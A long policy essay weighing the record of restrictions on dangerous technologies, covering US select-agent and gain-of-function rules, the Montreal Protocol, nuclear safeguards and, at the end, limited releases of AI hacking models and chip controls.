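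Even these lower figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Congress greatly increased biodefence funding while tightening security, and *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase. When funding for a small field grows suddenly, much of the money goes on new buildings and inexperienced teams, and the extra projects may be less productive than the first ones. Some of it pays for developing and testing vaccines, which may protect more people than publishing papers does. Morse adds that the study did not allow for the rising cost of laboratory animals or work in high-security laboratories.

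Interviews help show which burdens the rules did cause. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says that some researchers reported that paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money went on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's biodefence institute, recalled that clearance for a top-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months, though army rules caused some of that delay. Her laboratory had also waited nine months for a virus sample from an American soldier who had died after falling ill in Afghanistan. Such a delay could lead to more deaths if the virus were spreading.

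The evidence on foreign collaboration is less clear than researchers' complaints suggest. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and rarer only for anthrax research without live, virulent bacteria, the work the rules should have affected least. The study also found that authors left the field faster than before, though some were probably graduate students who had finished their degrees. Even scientists who dislike the paperwork seldom want the rules abolished. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

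### Would the rules have stopped the letters?

The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, probably came from inside the country's own biodefence programme. In 2008, the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender. He had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of Ivins's colleagues still doubt the FBI's case.

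More defensive research may not always make a society safer, because each additional laboratory gives more people access to dangerous germs. By the end of 2012, the government had approved 13,171 people to work with select agents. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, to use an invented figure, there would be an attack about every eight years, or about every 76 years if the chance were one in a million. Doubling the number of people would double the risk in either case, so new research should promise a benefit large enough to outweigh the added risk.

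The 2002 rules would probably not have excluded Ivins, who already had official permission to work with anthrax. Later rules address insiders more directly. After a presidential order in 2010, the government picked out 13 of the most dangerous agents, and laboratories that hold them must keep assessing their staff and train them to report suspicious behaviour. But under this kind of monitoring, a scientist who fears losing his job may hide depression or avoid treatment.

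From 2004 to 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of lost or released select agents, and none concerned a theft. That is reassuring about break-ins, but an insider could take a tiny sample without anyone noticing. The reports also don't show how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Germany offers a rough comparison. It relied on its existing licensing and safety laws after 2001 instead of adding a new biosecurity law, and it has not suffered a comparable attack either. But such attacks are so rare that both countries might have avoided one even under very different rules.

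Some evidence suggests that access matters. In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo but infected nobody, apparently because it had only a harmless vaccine strain. Registration also gives police a list of suspects and a crime to charge. Basic controls on possession and transfer are probably worth the burden they impose, but it is much less likely that every form a laboratory has to fill in is. Casman gave the example of a rule requiring scientists to report the exact volume of samples each time they moved them between containers.

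### The pause of 2014

Security rules are based on the assumption that the danger is somebody taking a germ out of the laboratory. In gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities, the experiment itself may create the danger. Supporters say this work helps scientists recognise threatening changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that a virus more contagious than any in nature could escape and start a pandemic.

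In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked researchers whose experiments were already funded to stop them voluntarily. Routine testing of natural viruses could usually continue, and agencies could exempt work they considered urgent for public health or national security.

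The pause initially stopped 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the exempted MERS projects aimed to develop an animal model for testing treatments, which suggests that the pause had at first stopped some defensive work.

The possible benefit of laboratory rules depends on how likely an accident is. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated that a laboratory working with a contagious and deadly influenza virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments had helped to start the controversy, replied that with his safeguards such a pandemic would be likely to occur less than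 once in 33 billion years.

If the pause kept the other 11 projects closed for three years, and each was as dangerous as the work Lipsitch and Inglesby had in mind, the pause would have averted about a 0.3 to 3.3 per cent chance of a pandemic. On Fouchier's figure, the benefit would be practically zero. The first estimate is too high for the pause as a whole, because many of the projects were less dangerous. But Fouchier's figure is hard to believe, because it allows almost no chance that his own assumptions are wrong. An influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared almost unchanged in 1977 and spread round the world, and most experts think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

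Any harm from the pause is also hard to identify. Researchers complained that they lost time and that young scientists left the field, but no vaccine or drug is known to have been delayed by it. If the benefits of these experiments are mostly long-term, the three-year pause might have done harm that nobody can trace.

In December 2017, the government lifted the three-year pause and required a special panel to review the most dangerous proposals before they were funded. This was a real safeguard but a narrow one, since the panel examined only a handful of projects in its first years. It approved further influenza work and kept much of its reasoning secret. In 2023, the government's own biosecurity advisers recommended wider and more open reviews.

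The scope of the pause also caused trouble. In 2016, NIH officials decided that it did not cover experiments on bat coronaviruses that an American non-profit was supporting at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That decision became bitterly controversial after Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan. There is no public proof that the pandemic began with laboratory work, but the suspicion that it did was a major reason for the next restriction.

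### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It suspended such research in the United States until the government wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. The order also required officials to revise or replace a broader review system that the previous administration had designed and that was to take effect the next day.

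The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Until then, scientists had to work under a suspension with unclear limits. Press reports in July 2025 said that the NIH had told researchers to stop dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The tuberculosis bacterium is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Many tuberculosis researchers study antibiotic resistance because it is already a major reason patients die. A rule that stops this work leaves people exposed to an existing disease, much as the reactor closures left people exposed to coal smoke.

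The final policy is broader than the 2014 pause. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it covers work with any biological agent that could produce one of several dangerous results and have serious consequences for society. Earlier American policies relied mainly on lists of germs. A test based on results can cover a harmless germ that an experiment makes dangerous, which avoids one weakness Casadevall and Relman saw in lists. But institutions must then assess all their life sciences research, including projects nobody had thought risky.

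The policy bans federal funding for research that meets the definition of dangerous. Research that might meet the definition can still get funding, but a government-wide independent board must first review its risks and benefits. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. These penalties may lead cautious universities to abandon even permitted projects.

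The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says that closing down several of the categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, proposes spending more on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research. ASM represents many scientists who could lose grants, but its concern about the policy's breadth is reasonable given what happened to the tuberculosis studies. The government replies that some experiments are too dangerous to justify under any circumstances, and that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products. Both sides could be right if the board can distinguish those experiments from work on essential medical products.

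Nobody can yet count the projects that the new policy has stopped or exempted, because agencies have until mid-November to issue their instructions. The policy mainly covers federally funded research, so private companies and foreign laboratories that need no American money can continue their work, though officials will consider extending the controls to private companies. If the most dangerous experiments move to places with weaker safeguards, the risk of an accident may rise even as American laboratories become safer. CIDRAP quotes Segal as calling the policy a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards, but foreign laboratories have less reason to accept those standards once American funding and partners have gone.

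## Restrictions that worked: the ozone treaty and nuclear safeguards

The Montreal Protocol has ended almost all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nuclear inspections have helped keep the number of countries with nuclear weapons below ten. Both have a much better record than the treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke for most of two decades and which gave no inspector the right to check. These two restrictions are the best evidence that a restriction can protect the world for decades without creating a worse danger, although cheating, exemptions and war have exposed weaknesses in both.

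### What the Montreal Protocol banned

The ozone layer lies about 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they were cheap, non-flammable and non-toxic. But CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a loss now called the ozone hole.

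Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The first version required industrial countries only to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1999. Governments later turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for industrial countries and in 2010 for developing ones, and added other chemicals to the list. Experts review the science at least every four years, so governments could start with a cut that industry could manage and tighten it as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

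Substitutes came quickly because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and expected to profit from selling the replacements. Where there was no good substitute, governments allowed exceptions. Asthma patients kept their CFC inhalers until companies had developed alternatives, and airlines still fill some fire extinguishers with recycled halons, chemicals that companies may no longer make for this purpose. Without these exceptions, the treaty would have removed protections that people needed.

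Developing countries also had financial reasons to join. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes a Multilateral Fund that helps them meet their obligations, mostly through UN agencies and the World Bank. Vietnam, which joined in 1994, has stopped using CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride. The treaty countered the usual problem of selective compliance by barring members from trading the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost both suppliers and customers.

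The fund may now be weakening. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, estimated that the following three years would require $1.23–1.69 billion. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, over a quarter less than for 2024–2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

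The separate deadlines for rich and poor countries also encouraged smuggling. In the 1990s, people brought CFCs into the United States from places where factories could still make them, because owners of old car air conditioners would pay well for them. This was a nuisance, but world production kept falling.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the listed chemicals, and atmospheric measurements confirm the reduction. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that chlorine from controlled chemicals in the lower atmosphere fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year between 2016 and 2020. According to NASA, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole.

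According to the 2022 assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 on average elsewhere. The full report of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the hole in any one year is poor evidence of whether the treaty works, because it depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 the ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). A year later, the hole was the largest in a decade, covering 27 million square kilometres. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that an unusually strong ring of polar winds had prolonged the depletion. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million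 square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

Ozone recovery is clearest over Antarctica and in the upper stratosphere. The 2022 assessment reports only limited evidence, with low confidence, that total ozone is recovering elsewhere. It reports no sign of recovery in the lower stratosphere, where models had predicted a small recovery. Scientists know that the treaty stopped the damage from getting much worse, but they are less sure how much the ozone layer has recovered.

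Chemists understand how chlorine destroys ozone, so it is much easier to estimate what would have happened without this treaty than without a ban on some rare weapon. In 2009, Newman and other scientists simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065. That overstates the treaty's benefit, because governments would have acted before then without it; the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so even a ban ten or twenty years later would have exposed people to much more ultraviolet light for most of a lifetime, a far greater harm than any the treaty caused.

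### Catching the rogue CFC-11

The treaty's most serious known violation came to light in 2018 and involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Scientists can work out how much of such a gas people are releasing without visiting a factory. Let M be the amount in the air, ΔM its change over a year, E the year's emissions and τ the average time the gas survives. Then

E = ΔM + M/τ.

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, so natural processes remove about 2 per cent of it each year. If the air holds roughly 5 million tonnes, they remove about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released the other 50,000. If the yearly fall then slows to 37,000 tonnes, emissions have grown by about 13,000 tonnes a year.

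*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the amount of the gas in the atmosphere had declined steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. It estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

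The researchers had to rule out explanations other than new production. Changes in the movement of air through the stratosphere could have slowed the decline in CFC-11. Their more detailed simulations showed that the rise in emissions might be as little as half their main estimate, but emissions had still risen. Old buildings and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but the increase did not match the pattern expected from past production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who had not worked on the study, called it "rogue production", according to the Associated Press (2018).

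Researchers then used stations in South Korea and Japan, which record a spike when the wind blows from a polluting region. They traced the winds backwards and placed much of the increase in eastern China. Separately, Chinese foam makers admitted to EIA investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's government inspected the industry and closed illegal plants. Between 2018 and 2019, world emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, returning to roughly their average for 2008–2012. Axios' *UN report* (2023) relayed the UN panel's conclusion that the ozone layer's recovery was back on course.

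If the central estimate is right, the cheats had released about 90,000 extra tonnes by the end of 2018, which is less than 2 per cent of the CFC-11 already in the air. They had also put a very uncertain amount into foam that will leak for decades. Six years passed between the rise in emissions and its publication. That delay is tolerable for a chemical that does its damage slowly, but it would be disastrous for a weapon that can kill millions in a week.

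Tracing the emissions also depended on having stations in the right place. According to the 2022 assessment, scientists found the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions, but gaps in the network were among the reasons they could not determine whether all of them had stopped. The assessment warned that many parts of the world have too few stations to trace a similar violation, and that several satellite instruments would soon retire. In September 2026, WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Governments that cut monitoring to save money while a treaty is working may not find out if the treaty later fails.

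A legal exemption will probably do more lasting damage than the illegal foam. The protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or ingredients for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape. The share that escapes now appears to be about 3.6 per cent, and feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At that rate, the ozone layer at middle latitudes could recover about seven years later.

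### Substitutes that warm the climate

Companies first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. By pushing manufacturers towards them, the protocol replaced part of the danger to the ozone layer with a danger to the climate, much as the nuclear closures replaced the danger from reactors with harm from coal smoke.

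When the protocol's members cut CFCs to protect the ozone layer, they also limited global warming, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Germany, in contrast, made a second problem worse by solving the first. The 2022 assessment estimates that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals will avoid 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme case in which their use keeps growing by at least 3 per cent a year.

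In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs, the substitutes, by about 80 per cent by 2047. Full compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The secretariat serves the treaty, so it has an interest in reporting success, but the timing is consistent with the deadlines for the first cuts.

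HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is mostly a by-product of making an HCFC, shows why official reports should not be relied on alone. The 2022 assessment found that emissions might be eight times larger than expected. Some factories that should be destroying the gas may be releasing it, and delegates were still discussing the discrepancy in Kigali in November 2026. One of the protocol's main advantages over the American encryption limits is that countries can add new chemicals and correct earlier choices. The weak encryption methods that resulted from the American limits stayed in software for years after the government relaxed the rules.

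### Counting uranium and plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country can produce these only with large, specialised plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may obtain nuclear technology for peaceful use.

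The inspectors work much like auditors. The operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and the inspectors calculate what is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples to check each nuclear operator's figures. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved material between visits. The agency estimates that somebody could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

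Even good accounting can miss a bomb's worth of plutonium in a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as scales. In 2025, they spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

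### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the 1990s, the agency checked mainly the material that governments had declared. Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969, and its declared material was in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, where the agency's inspectors had regularly checked the declared buildings but had no routine right to look in the others.

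In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which foreigners could inspect. Iraq then expanded its secret nuclear work, out of inspectors' reach.

The failure led to several changes. Inspectors began wiping surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment even after a government has removed the equipment. The agency made more use of satellite pictures and intelligence from member states. In 1997, it introduced the Additional Protocol, which requires a country to declare far more of its nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has a reason to refuse.

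In 1992, inspectors used the new methods in North Korea, and their samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can warn other governments, but they can't make those governments act or make a determined country stop.

### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

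The gap between nine and 20 does not measure what inspections achieved. Kennedy was seeking support for a nuclear test ban, so he had reason to stress the danger, and he was describing a world in which such efforts failed. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s partly because a bomb would have taken money from its ordinary forces. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because Pakistan and North Korea are much poorer than dozens of countries that have no bomb.

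These explanations depend partly on the treaty. In the 1970s, the United States made South Korea and Taiwan give up weapons work by threatening to withdraw its support, but it could use that leverage only when it knew what they were doing. An ally is also more likely to trust a promise of protection if its neighbours are not secretly arming. Argentina and Brazil, which had competing nuclear programmes, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other. The inspections let each government check that the other had stopped, but they did not end the rivalry by themselves, since both countries had already returned to civilian rule and relations had improved.

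Sharing peaceful technology has sometimes helped countries build bombs. India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then tightened their rules. Even so, a country that enriches uranium for power stations has already done most of the work needed to enrich it for weapons.

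The inspections probably prevented some countries from getting the bomb, though nobody can say how many. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, although Max More cited these weapons as a failure of control.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran is the hardest current test of nuclear safeguards. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and gave inspectors extra access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. By June 2025, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons. By the agency's standard, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency knew the exact amount because its inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day.

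On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined, bombing the main enrichment sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has since refused to let them return to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and although the heavy fighting wound down in April, there was still no settlement in November.

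The agency has had no reliable knowledge of the uranium since the first strikes. In a report of 13 November 2026, it could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were or what condition they were in, nor could it for another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in September, and the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

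The agency doesn't know exactly where one enrichment plant is. Iran declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the attacks began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) describes the planned visit and rightly cautions that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that in October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there were no signs that Iran had tried to rebuild the damaged sites. His statement offers some reassurance about the known sites but very little about a hidden one.

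Iran argues that inspections put it in danger. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and some Iranian officials have alleged that confidential inspection data reached Israel and helped it choose targets. Iran also objected in November 2026 when the US State Department offered $20 million for information about its nuclear work, suggesting that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied in a letter that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

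No public evidence shows that inspection data guided the bombing. The main enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for more than fifteen years, and Israel had its own spies, who stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The worry still has some basis, because inspectors know which rooms hold which material, and attackers would find that useful. Grossi's letter concerns future protection, so it does not settle what happened before the war.

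Both attacks followed critical findings by the IAEA, but this does not show that the findings caused them. More favourable findings might not have prevented them. In early 2003, the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States still invaded.

Iran has used the charge, true or not, to help justify keeping inspectors out, and the rest of the world now knows less about the uranium than it did before the bombing. The strikes destroyed enrichment equipment, which probably slowed any attempt to make a bomb, but they may also have increased Iran's desire for one. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, says inspectors may return to the damaged sites only after the war ends permanently and Iran's other conditions are met. The inspections did not fail until the war stopped them, so Iran is stronger evidence that safeguards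 need political protection than that they are useless.

### When restrictions hold

Both treaties control something that only a limited number of large factories can make. A government can watch those factories and punish their owners. By contrast, anybody with a computer could copy Phil Zimmermann's encryption program once he had released it, and a laboratory can grow bacteria from a tiny sample.

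Cheating also leaves physical traces, such as a gas in the air or particles on a wall, but a government can hide the particles more easily. China could not stop CFC-11 from drifting to stations in South Korea, while Iraq could keep inspectors out of a building. Nuclear safeguards therefore depend much more on cooperation and lose most of their value when it ends.

Substitutes reduce the temptation to cheat. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, so customers barely noticed the ban. No civilian technology can replace a nuclear weapon, but a powerful ally can for some countries. Alliances may therefore make safeguards acceptable, which is one reason to be cautious about treating the two as competing explanations.

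Inspectors in both systems mainly watch materials and equipment, so they do not need a file on every citizen. A tyrant who seized their records would learn little about whom to arrest. The Dutch register was dangerous because it listed people. Records of materials can still be sensitive, as Iran's complaint illustrates, but they mostly endanger facilities and the people who work in them.

Finally, countries that comply must be better off than those that refuse. The ozone treaty achieved this with money and access to trade. The nuclear bargain is less convincing, because a government deciding whether to readmit inspectors can compare Libya with North Korea. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea kept its programme, built the bomb and has not been invaded.

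## Limits on AI: restricted models and tracked chips

Governments might control the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models much as they control uranium or CFCs, because only a few factories can make them. The finished model is harder to control because it is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy can duplicate. In 2026, companies withheld their most capable hacking tools from the public, and the US Congress moved towards tracking chips sold abroad. Each measure can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it, so how much it helps depends largely on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

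### Should powerful AI stay in few hands?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue for controls on AI. They begin with groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A capable model could help such a group design a germ, find the materials to make it, and spread it.

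In two fields, they think the same model would help defenders less than attackers. An engineered germ could spread long before anyone had a cure. Power and water companies often run software that nobody has patched for years, because the system can't stop for an update or the developer has gone out of business, and an attacker needs only one flaw. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The three therefore want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, and developers to guard weights against theft. They also want public models to refuse dangerous requests, except from customers, such as virologists, whose identity and work the company has checked.

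Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, and argue that such policies make a society less resilient. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so a limit must become stricter every year to have the same effect. Malicious users ignore licences. Limits also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as computer worms exploited the near-universal use of Windows in the 2000s. Officials who rely on limits also neglect other defences, so a leak does more damage.

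They would rather strengthen the defences between an AI model and a disaster. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for instance, work whether or not the attacker used AI. They also think that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. This argument is persuasive for a web browser, which updates itself. But if a water company can't install a patch, a model that finds the flaw is of little use to the company and very useful to an attacker.

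The comparison between chips and uranium has a weakness too. A given bomb design always needs about the same amount of uranium, whereas better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI ability. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that the most capable models will still need the most chips, since computing power has so far predicted performance very well. But that applies to training a model, and using one takes much less computing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Chip controls do little to stop a group that has already downloaded such a model.

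The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks and his co-authors want technology that favours defenders to spread widely, and describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time to strengthen infrastructure. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare, but they say it lasts a few months at most and fear that governments trying to extend it would end up licensing research. Even *AI is not normal technology*, an essay that rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI, agrees that the West must not slow its own defences.

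They differ mainly over whether those few months justify the limit's drawbacks. The answer also depends on how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that releasing models openly could make a future superintelligence harder to control, though they consider that danger speculative.

### Who received the hacking models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company did not yet have safeguards to reliably block its most dangerous uses. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let attackers crash any machine they could connect to. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than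 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools like these. About 200 organisations had them, at most about one in a thousand of those that might need them. Small hospitals, schools and local governments benefited only indirectly, when a partner fixed software that they also used.

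OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

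OpenAI has a commercial interest in these decisions because it regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Without a list of the testers, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI chose those who most needed protection. It planned to offer the features more widely through its defensive security programme. Anthropic expanded its own programme on 6 October, offering three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks. A qualified professional outside the chosen organisations could therefore have waited about six months for a Mythos model.

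Relying on a single supplier carried its own risk. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mythos 5 had been open only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). As a result, the defenders Anthropic had selected lost access to the newest tool.

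The damage was probably small, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Fable was back in use by July, when Hugging Face's staff tried it. Still, a single letter to one company had cut off defenders in many countries on the same day, the kind of fragility Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The selected defenders found many more flaws than before. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version. Anthropic was describing its own product, but outsiders have checked some of its figures. The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Reviewers, nearly all from independent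 security firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious.

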